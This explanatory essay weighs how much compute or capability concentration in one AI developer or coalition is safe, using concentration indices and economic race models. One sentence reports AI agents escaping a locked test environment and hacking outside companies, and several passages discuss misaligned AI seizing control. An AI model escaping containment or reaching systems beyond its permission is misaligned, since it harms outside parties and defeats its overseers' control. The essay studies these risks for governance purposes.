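# How Much Compute or Capability Concentration Is Safe for One AI Developer or Coalition

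## What concentration means and why both extremes are dangerous

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. They need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that steer the technology, disagree about how much compute any one developer should hold.

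Governments, investors and chip suppliers can help a developer that takes safety seriously gain more compute, hold it where it is, or cut it back. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the usual test case. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the company's existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. The Week's press round-up, *Anthropic* (2026), reports a former employee's claim that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the firm "to acquire more power". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes the opposite view, objecting that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier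 and on what.

The same choice arises for a coalition, a group of states or companies that pools compute or coordinates its AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a plan for a US-led allied project that would reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to perhaps one, and calls this a concentration of power.

### Four meanings of concentration

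People who argue about concentration often mean different things by it. Compute is concentrated when a few actors hold most of the chips. Capability is concentrated when the best models of one or a few developers are well ahead of everyone else's. Sales are concentrated when a few firms supply most of the AI that people use, and control is concentrated when a few people decide which tasks AI systems take on and whose orders they follow.

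Compute, capability, sales and control can easily be concentrated to different degrees. Suppose one company trains the best model in the world on rented chips and licenses it to fifty hosting firms, whose millions of customers use it. The company has the capability, but others own the chips, the fifty firms share the sales, and the customers have day-to-day control. Now suppose one country has ten equal developers, and a government can order all ten to obey it. Compute, capability and sales look well spread, but the government controls all ten developers.

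The hosting example follows *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an online essay that separates the development of AI, the provision of AI services and control over them. The essay adds that a single misaligned AI agent (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could seize the world only if control had become unified. A few dominant developers would not be enough while many users still directed the systems. One reader objected that the three are linked, because whoever holds the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off and so gains control. The reply was that Amazon owns the servers it rents out but lets customers run them as they like, because it depends on their payments and could never use all those machines itself.

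That reply is weaker for a frontier developer than for Amazon. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company that can put most of its chips to work on its own research has less reason to keep renting them out. It may still do so because it needs revenue and is bound by contracts. But if control over compute is dispersed only because chip owners need customers, it will not stay dispersed once that need ends.

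### Why compute is the thing people count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms (the procedures by which a model learns from data) and compute. Compute is the easiest of these to see from outside, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw large amounts of power. A seller can refuse to ship chips, and an inspector can count them and rate their speed. Ideas and trained models are harder to control, because people can carry ideas in their heads and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it like any other file.

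Compute also strongly affects who leads. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, progress shared across the industry, and each developer's private methods. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in algorithms were worth a factor of 7.5.

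Below the frontier, methods matter far more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. A developer's share of compute is therefore a decent guide to whether it can lead, but a poor guide to whether it can reach a given dangerous capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues also count only the training run itself, and leave out the chips a developer uses for experiments and for running its models.

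Economists summarise a set of shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in percent, s₂ the second's, and so on. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's explainer *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600, slightly more than four equal firms. If one firm held 70 percent and three held 10 percent each, the index would be 5,200.

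These figures are easier to picture as a number of equal-sized firms, which is 10,000 divided by the index. An index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms, and a monopoly corresponds to one. The lopsided market with one firm at 70 percent has four firms but gets the same score as a market of 1.9 equal firms.

How concentrated the industry appears depends on what counts as an actor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a concentration index of around 490 for frontier models in 2025 when each developer counts separately, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. When developers are grouped by country, the provisional 2026 figure is above 5,500, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. Someone worried about abuses by one company and someone worried about abuses by one state could therefore disagree about whether the same industry is concentrated.

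The index doesn't measure power either. Akimitsu cites a warning by the economist Carl Shapiro that high concentration may only mean that efficient firms have won customers. For AI, the index also doesn't measure capability lead, which is how far one developer's best model is ahead of the next developer's, usually in months. Four developers with equal compute score 2,500 whether their models are equally good or one of them is a year ahead.

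### Too little power

A careful developer that is too weak has trouble sparing compute for safety research, which uses the same chips as its other work. In Gan's baseline scenario, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the top human experts, and it assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. If the developer moves compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, customers get 11.5 percent less service and the chance of losing control falls to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same change lowers it to 14 percent.

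Gan chose those probabilities by judgement, so the estimated benefit is only as reliable as those guesses. It is more certain that a company that needs every customer to survive cannot give up a tenth of its service. In the model, safety knowledge grows with the share of compute used for safety, whatever the total, so the model gives little support for making the careful developer huge. The developer benefits from having room to give something up, and a mid-sized company with patient investors might have more room than a giant with impatient ones.

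Slowing down is harder still. Gan's developer may delay each new capability by at most 12 months, a limit that represents a rival who could overtake it. Anthropic has made the same point about itself, arguing in June 2026 that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field and little else (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the Anthropic Institute warned that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

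This may exaggerate how much competition constrains developers. After OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies, chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced the firm to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a frontier developer can pause on its own for a while, but how long is disputed.

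A weak developer also has less influence. Anthropic says that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and so its rivals must compete on safety. A company with few customers and an outdated model would struggle to put that pressure on its rivals.

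All three arguments come mostly from the company that would gain from them, and any developer could make them about its own rivals. They also assume that the developer will use its strength for caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), goes through complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The complaints cover deals for $500 billion in compute, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026), asks why a sudden leap in machine intelligence would make anyone safer merely because it happened at Anthropic first. Good intentions do not make an AI safe if the leading company does not know how to control it.

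### Too much power

The plainest danger of too much concentration is abuse. People trying to seize a country have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and enough refusals could stop them. Anthropic calls these soldiers and officials the "many hands" and warns that AI could replace them. It wants its own models to refuse such work, even when Anthropic makes the request. This check on Anthropic has an obvious weakness, since the company can retrain its models.

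A developer's good character at the outset offers little protection. *AI centralization and the one ring* suggests that a fair number of ordinary people would do terrible things with absolute power. It argues that society works anyway because people of roughly similar power depend on one another and so keep each other in check. A person or organisation that no longer needs anyone else loses that restraint. A developer that is careful today could therefore become a different kind of organisation as it grows, even if nobody with bad intentions takes it over. The argument rests on general observation of people and institutions, and it gives no estimate of how large a developer would have to be before the restraint fails.

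A very powerful developer could also be wrong about the safety of its own model, and nobody outside would have the means to show it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and revenue from those customers buys more compute. Researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge the leader's claims about its systems. Heim and colleagues warn that central control over large amounts of compute would tempt companies to capture their regulators and tempt officials to abuse their position.

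Concentration can also make accidental failures more widespread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures stop being isolated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. A hidden flaw in one model harms a tenth of the system if hospitals, banks and power companies use ten unrelated models, but if they all use the same one, it affects all of them at once and leaves no sound model to fall back on. Concentration can also reduce the risk of widespread failure by making theft easier to prevent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project has less surface to defend against thieves, and a stolen model is another way for one failure to reach everybody.

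There may be no safe range between these dangers. Suppose a careful developer needs a twelve-month lead before it can safely slow down, but a six-month lead is enough to overpower everyone else. Every level would then be unsafe in one way or the other. If the two figures were reversed, a lead between six and twelve months would avoid both dangers.

### What a limit could be measured in

The simplest proposals concern the number of developers. Forethought compares having one Western project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) with having several. A single project would end racing among Western developers (going faster, or doing less safety work, than they would if their rivals weren't doing the same). It would also concentrate power, and its effect on racing with China is unclear.

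A second kind of limit would give the leading developer a lead of enough months to slow down but not enough to dominate. Other proposals would set shares of compute, either by capping one developer's share of the world's total or by reserving a minimum share of a company's own compute for particular uses. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed minimum shares for safety research and for customers.

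Another test is whether a leading developer or coalition that tried to impose its will could be stopped by rival developers, other states, and its own staff and soldiers acting together. This test follows from the worry about "many hands", and the answer depends on armies and laws as much as on chips.

The last kind is a standard of accountability. Anthropic judges any gain in power by whether it was acquired fairly, whether courts, elections and a free press can check it, and whether it happened in the open. Amodei wants "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", including the "good" actors he would empower (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This standard sets no maximum size, so a very large developer overseen by working courts and inspectors could pass it, while a small, secretive one could fail.

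## Models of how the number of developers changes the risk

Suppose that each of several AI projects has a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically, and that the failures are independent, meaning one project's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing. If any single failure is fatal for everyone, the world survives only if every project succeeds. With five projects, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the risk is 41 percent. If disaster requires all five to fail, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. With only one project, the risk is 10 percent in both cases.

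The 41 percent figure applies to a weakest-link problem, in which the worst project determines what happens to everyone, as with an escaped superintelligence that nobody could contain. The 0.001 percent figure applies if every project is a backup for the others, for instance because aligned models could contain a rogue one. Reality may lie in between. If the world could survive one failure among the five but not two, the risk would be 8.1 percent, slightly less than with a single project. So whether five projects are safer than one depends heavily on whether anyone could contain the first failure. If nobody could, each of the five would have to cut its risk to about 2 percent to match one project at 10 percent.

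Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because developers copy one another's methods. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe this with a correlation ρ that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (the projects succeed or fail together). If each of two projects fails with probability λ, then

chance that both fail = λ² + ρλ(1 − λ)

If two projects each have a failure probability λ of 10 percent, the chance that both fail rises from 1 percent to 5.5 percent to 10 percent as the correlation ρ between their failures goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The chance that at least one fails drops from 19 percent to 14.5 percent to 10 percent, which is the risk from a single project. Similar projects therefore add less danger when any failure is fatal, but they also make worse backups for each other.

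All of this assumes the 10 percent is fixed, but developers choose how carefully to work, and the number of rivals affects that choice. Economists have built several models of this effect, and their results differ on whether having more developers makes each one more reckless.

### Why two can be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose only how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and raise the developer's chance of winning a prize. But if any developer's restrictions are looser than a threshold that nobody knows in advance, a catastrophe destroys everyone. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least careful developer.

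In this model, a developer that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without gaining any safety, so it does better by loosening its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own choice, all developers have the same restrictions, and the one that most wants the prize determines how loose they are. Adding a careful developer to a group of reckless ones does not improve safety, because the newcomer either becomes equally reckless or loses.

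How reckless they become depends on what a developer gains by loosening its restrictions a little further. When N developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning. The gain is proportional to the chance of winning times the chance of losing:

(1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = (N − 1)/N²

This is 0 for one developer, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. It is zero for a sole developer because that developer has already won, and low for ten because a small improvement seldom decides the winner.

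A developer weighs the gain from recklessness against its own loss if it causes a catastrophe. Most of that loss stays the same as rivals are added, because the developer dies whether it has one rival or nine. In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the harm it does as the number of polluters grows, and so pollutes more. Since the gain from recklessness shrinks with more rivals while most of the loss does not, two developers can be the most dangerous number.

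Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. Let v be the value of the prize to the keenest developer, measured against its loss from a catastrophe, and let α measure how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology. In the safest equilibrium,

risk = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss (v = 0.1) and α is 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent with two developers, 5.2 percent with four and 2.6 percent with ten. If α is 30, so that a developer with a small technical edge nearly always wins, the risk is 42, 35 and 21 percent respectively. The risk depends much more on how decisive an edge is than on the number of developers. If an edge is decisive enough, every developer drops all its restrictions, however little it values the prize.

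Two developers create the most risk only if the keenest developer values the prize no more than it fears a catastrophe, meaning that v, the ratio of the two, is at most 1. By the same formula, three developers create more risk than two if v exceeds 1, and four create more than three if v exceeds 5. Polborn thinks v is unlikely to exceed 1, because a developer with a v above 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and destroying the world.

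The result also assumes that newcomers value the prize no more highly than the existing developers do. With v at 0.1 and α at 3, adding a third developer of the same kind to a field of two lowers the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 percent. If the third developer values the prize twice as highly as the others, the risk rises to 11 percent. A larger field is more likely to include an unusually reckless developer, and in practice this could easily outweigh the reduction in risk from adding developers.

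Nothing forces developers into the safest equilibrium. If all the others have dropped every restriction, a developer gains nothing by keeping its own, so no developer keeping any restrictions is always a possible outcome. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the best outcome available, and shows that they would if they moved one after another.

The zero for a single developer deserves some suspicion. Polborn's prize has a fixed value, so a developer without rivals gains nothing from stronger technology and has no reason to take risks. A real monopolist could sell a stronger model for more. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a monopolist deciding when to release a new system pays for only part of the harm it might cause and collects only part of the benefit. Its choice matches society's interest only if

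total harm / the firm's liability = 1 + (consumers' gain / the firm's profit)

Suppose the harm would be 20 times what the firm has to pay, and consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns. Society's total gain is then three times the firm's, but its loss is 20 times the firm's, so even without competitors the firm releases systems that society would consider too risky. Removing rivals ends the race but does not make the firm account for losses that fall on other people.

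### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers than Polborn's model from a year earlier. In the earlier model, caution doesn't directly use up resources, since a developer only has to keep its restrictions tight. In the 2026 model, each firm must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does.

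In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

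A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Every firm loses 10 if there is a catastrophe, and the winner gains 10 if there isn't. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, while a firm that stays out and lets another win can expect −6. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which would leave them all at 0, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner.

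In this model, giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk if there are more. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This supports having a small field of well-resourced firms, but it does not show that one favoured firm should get more while its rivals get less.

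Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive the critical number from assumptions about what firms want, but nobody has measured firms' preferences well enough to say whether today's industry is above or below that number. AI executives' public statements are consistent with either case. A company that warns of catastrophe while investing billions may be racing even though its expected payoff is negative, or it may expect to win something worth the risk.

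### What makes a developer accept one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between several developers over the same period of rapid progress as Gan's single-developer model. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

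Gan adds up the danger over time to get a cumulative hazard, H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. The central quantity is the value of a month, V, which is how much H falls if AI arrives one month later. Delay lowers H by giving safety research more time. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also raises H by leaving dangerous models in use for longer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and no developer would have reason to slow down.

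A developer speeds up as long as it gains more from arriving a month sooner than it loses from the added hazard. One gain is getting money sooner, because the developer discounts later money at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month.

The other gain comes from the contest. One developer wins a commercial prize worth Π, and every developer keeps a business worth B if the world survives. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. When N developers are level, arriving a month sooner raises a developer's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N², which contains the same factor as in Polborn's model. Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by what the developer can expect to own gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own.

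Against these gains stands the hazard. Gan divides the industry's hazard equally among the developers' models, so a month of extra speed by one developer adds only V/N to the total. The developer stops speeding up where cost and gain are equal:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle, meaning how much safety a month of delay must add before a racing developer will accept the delay. The hurdle is only r under a common rule that binds all developers to the same pace, because nobody gains or loses a head start and the industry takes into account all the hazard that its speed creates.

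Gan sets N at 3, κ at 0.075 a month and π at one half, which gives a racing hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each developer counting only a third of the hazard, and 7.5 from the contest. At this hurdle, the three developers keep racing even though a month's delay by all of them would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, they would keep slowing down until another month's delay reduced the risk by only a thirty-third as much.

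| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
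| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 percent for three developers is an input that Gan takes, together with the 18 months and the three companies, from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan then chooses κ so that three racing developers spend half their compute on research. The other rows are results that depend on this starting point. Four and five developers get the same figure because in both cases research reaches its maximum of 95 percent of compute, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety.

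If N is 1, the racing hurdle is r, the same as under a common rule. Merging all developers into one would therefore cut the risk all the way to 6 percent. This result assumes that the merged company would wait almost six years while spending next to nothing on better models, and that no foreign competitor would overtake it. If the longest safe delay is 12 months, even perfect coordination leaves the risk at 47 percent, not far below the 53 percent for two developers that race.

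Making the prize depend less on arriving early can also weaken the race, without merging developers. With three developers, halving that dependence lowers the risk to 49 percent, a larger improvement than removing one of the three. Customers who could easily switch to a later and better model would lower κ in this way.

### How much depends on the starting risk

Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent, one forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The risk is then 25 percent under racing and 3.8 percent under a common rule. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times in the 75 percent case. Competition still makes the race faster and more dangerous, but coordination now lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

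At the lower starting risk, the contest is also no longer the larger cause of racing. When the starting risk is 75 percent, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. This overstates the contest's share, because the two causes of racing multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain three times the weight. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. With a starting risk of 25 percent, that average is 44 percent.

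Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for extremely bad outcomes. Gan's account of the race does not work at those levels, because below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push developers past the 50 percent research share without any contest between them. The length of the period also matters, because no value of κ makes three developers settle on 50 percent if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. If κ instead keeps its original value, developers race at the 95 percent ceiling, and the risk is 77 percent for a nine-month period and 66 percent for a 36-month one.

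### Why the models disagree about numbers

Polborn finds that more rivals usually make each developer more careful, and Gan finds that they make each more reckless. Yet both models contain the same expression for what a developer gains from recklessness. Let q be the value of the prize relative to what else the developer would lose in a catastrophe, which is v in Polborn's model and Π/B in Gan's. Apart from a constant, the gain is

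(N − 1)q / (N² + Nq)

In Gan's main case q is 3, which gives 0.30 for two developers, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five, so the number of developers hardly matters on this measure alone.

The models disagree because they treat the hazard differently. In Polborn's model, a developer that moves ahead of the others raises the risk for everybody by the full amount and knows it. In Gan's main version, the total hazard at a given pace is the same for two developers as for ten, so each of ten adds only a tenth of it. A developer that weighs its gain against a tenth of the hazard behaves as if the gain were ten times larger. Multiplying the figures above by the number of developers gives 0.60, 1.00, 1.29 and 1.50, which rise steeply, whereas the original figures were almost flat. This is why Gan's racing hurdle climbs from 5.0 percent a month for two developers to 8.3 for three and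 10.6 for four.

Neither assumption is obviously right. Polborn's assumption fits a danger that comes only from the most powerful or least restricted model in existence. Gan's main version keeps the total fixed to isolate the effect of competition, and does not estimate what another developer would physically add. Ten separate efforts to build dangerous systems seem likely to be more hazardous at a given pace than two.

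Gan also tries a version in which every developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard, so a developer counts the same fraction of the danger however many rivals it has. The hurdle peaks at three developers and falls to about 8.0 percent a month for four and 7.5 for five, so individual developers can become more careful as the field grows. The total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five, because each newcomer is another possible source of failure, and this outweighs the change in behaviour.

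How a model allocates compute also matters. Gan assumes that each new developer has its own full stock of compute, so the total grows with the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among developers. Their comparison fits a case where a government splits one company's chips between two successors, while Gan's fits one where investors pay for a new company with new data centres, so a result about adding developers may not hold for breaking one up.

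Despite these differences, the models all predict that one developer, or several acting as one, would race less than two rivals. They differ on whether going from two rivals to four raises or lowers the risk. That depends mainly on whether each new developer adds a hazard of its own and on how reckless it is.

### Restraint by one developer, and shared findings

If competition causes the problem, a careful developer might ease it by slowing down alone, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some support for this idea. They find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, which could make private firms more cautious.

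Gan's estimate is less encouraging. When one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If one developer makes a milder cut, to 10 percent of compute, the share is similar. The risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made that cut.

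An 18-point reduction is still large for one company acting alone. But rivals do not always slow down in response. In Gan's model, a little restraint slows them only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. With Gan's ratio of 3, a little restraint slows the rival in a field of two, has no effect on rivals in a field of three, and speeds them up in a field of four. A careful developer therefore has more influence over the pace of a small field than of a large one.

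Requiring more safety research has a similar problem. If every developer must put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, racing developers put the remaining 75 percent into capability, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments, not to slow the race.

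Publication does better in the model than either. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward, which brings both the danger and the reward closer for everyone. Each developer therefore weighs the full hazard against the benefit of earlier arrival, and the pace falls to the level a common rule would set. Spreading capability evenly would thus have the same effect as placing it all in one company.

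Actual publication would fall well short of this. Delaying release by a few months would restore a head start, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever came out. Gan's hazard also covers only the loss of control over AI, not the danger that published findings could help someone build a weapon.

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading model is ahead of that knowledge. In one equilibrium, two equally advanced firms both pause while their models are only a little beyond what is safe, but both race once they are far beyond it. If the hazard rises in proportion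 to the distance beyond safety, the firms can still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can.

### Similar systems make rushing more attractive

Similarity between projects narrows the gap between the weakest-link and backup cases, and it also changes how firms behave. Choi and colleagues study two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its system turns out to be safe.

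Suppose two firms each have a system with a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. With the market to itself, a firm earns 1 in each period from a safe system and loses 4.5 if the system does harm. Releasing at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1, so if testing reveals every fault, the two firms together do best by waiting. Now suppose the first firm to release keeps 65 percent of the later market instead of 50. The extra 15 percent has value only if both systems are safe, since otherwise there is no rival to keep out. If the two systems' faults are independent, both are safe with probability 0.64, and the expected advantage is 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.096, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.1 from releasing early. If the systems share the same faults, both are safe with probability 0.8 and the advantage is 0.12, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

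Even in the independent case, the firms may rush. If both release at once, they share the early loss, so each loses less than it would by going first alone. Both waiting and both rushing are then stable outcomes, and fear of missing out can determine which one occurs. Choi and colleagues conclude that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the systems grow more alike.

When testing is poor, more competition could make developers more cautious about releasing systems. A firm whose system resembles its rival's can learn a lot by letting the rival release first. If both firms wait for this reason, they release fewer systems than would be best for the two of them together. The customers of whichever firm goes first would still bear the risk. The argument applies only to harm that people can stop by withdrawing the product, such as harm from a faulty medical assistant or a model that leaks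 private data, and not to harm from a system that cannot be switched off.

### Unequal developers and the fear of losing

Polborn, Gan, and Choi and colleagues all give their developers equal resources. In practice, developers are usually unequal, as when a careful developer has half the industry's compute and several smaller rivals share the rest. The right N is then unclear. One large firm and three small ones could count as four developers or, by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, as fewer than two if the large firm's share is big enough. The three small firms would matter as much as the large one in Polborn's model if their restrictions were looser, but much less in a model where danger grows with compute.

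Gan's payoffs also leave out prices and consumer demand, and Polborn's prize is a fixed sum. Both models therefore include the gains from having fewer developers but omit the usual harm of a monopoly, which is that customers pay more and get less. None of the models estimates its main quantities from the behaviour of real AI companies. Doing so would require evidence on how much a month's lead is worth in sales and how much a month of delay improves safety.

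Gan's model also leaves out abuse of power. In its high-risk case, merging two of three racing developers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. The merger would be worthwhile only if it added less than 22 points of risk from other dangers of similar gravity, including one of the two remaining developers seizing control. In the 25 percent case, even a perfect common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 points, so a merger could justify less than 21 points of added risk.

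The power a winner would gain can also make the race riskier. Polborn's v compares winning with losing but surviving. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled concluding that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which Polborn reads as a v of zero. Most people would give more weight to avoiding such a fate. If losing the AI race meant living under the winner's rule, v would rise for every developer and every government behind one. With two developers and α at 3, raising v from 0.1 to 1 increases the risk in Polborn's formula from 6.7 to 33 percent. Limiting what a winner could do to the losers would therefore make the race safer, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

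## Models of how large a lead a careful developer needs

Unlike the equal developers in Polborn's and Gan's models, a developer that is already ahead can use some of its lead for safety and still finish first. How much safety work it can do without losing the race depends on the size of the lead and on how badly its rivals want to win.

### A lead spent on safety

Much of the later work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Only the winner can cause a disaster.

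A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster the team would accept to prevent a perfectly safe victory by the rival and win instead, so a team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept a risk of up to 30 percent.

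Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader gains nothing by being less safe than this, and safety cannot exceed 1, so

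leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

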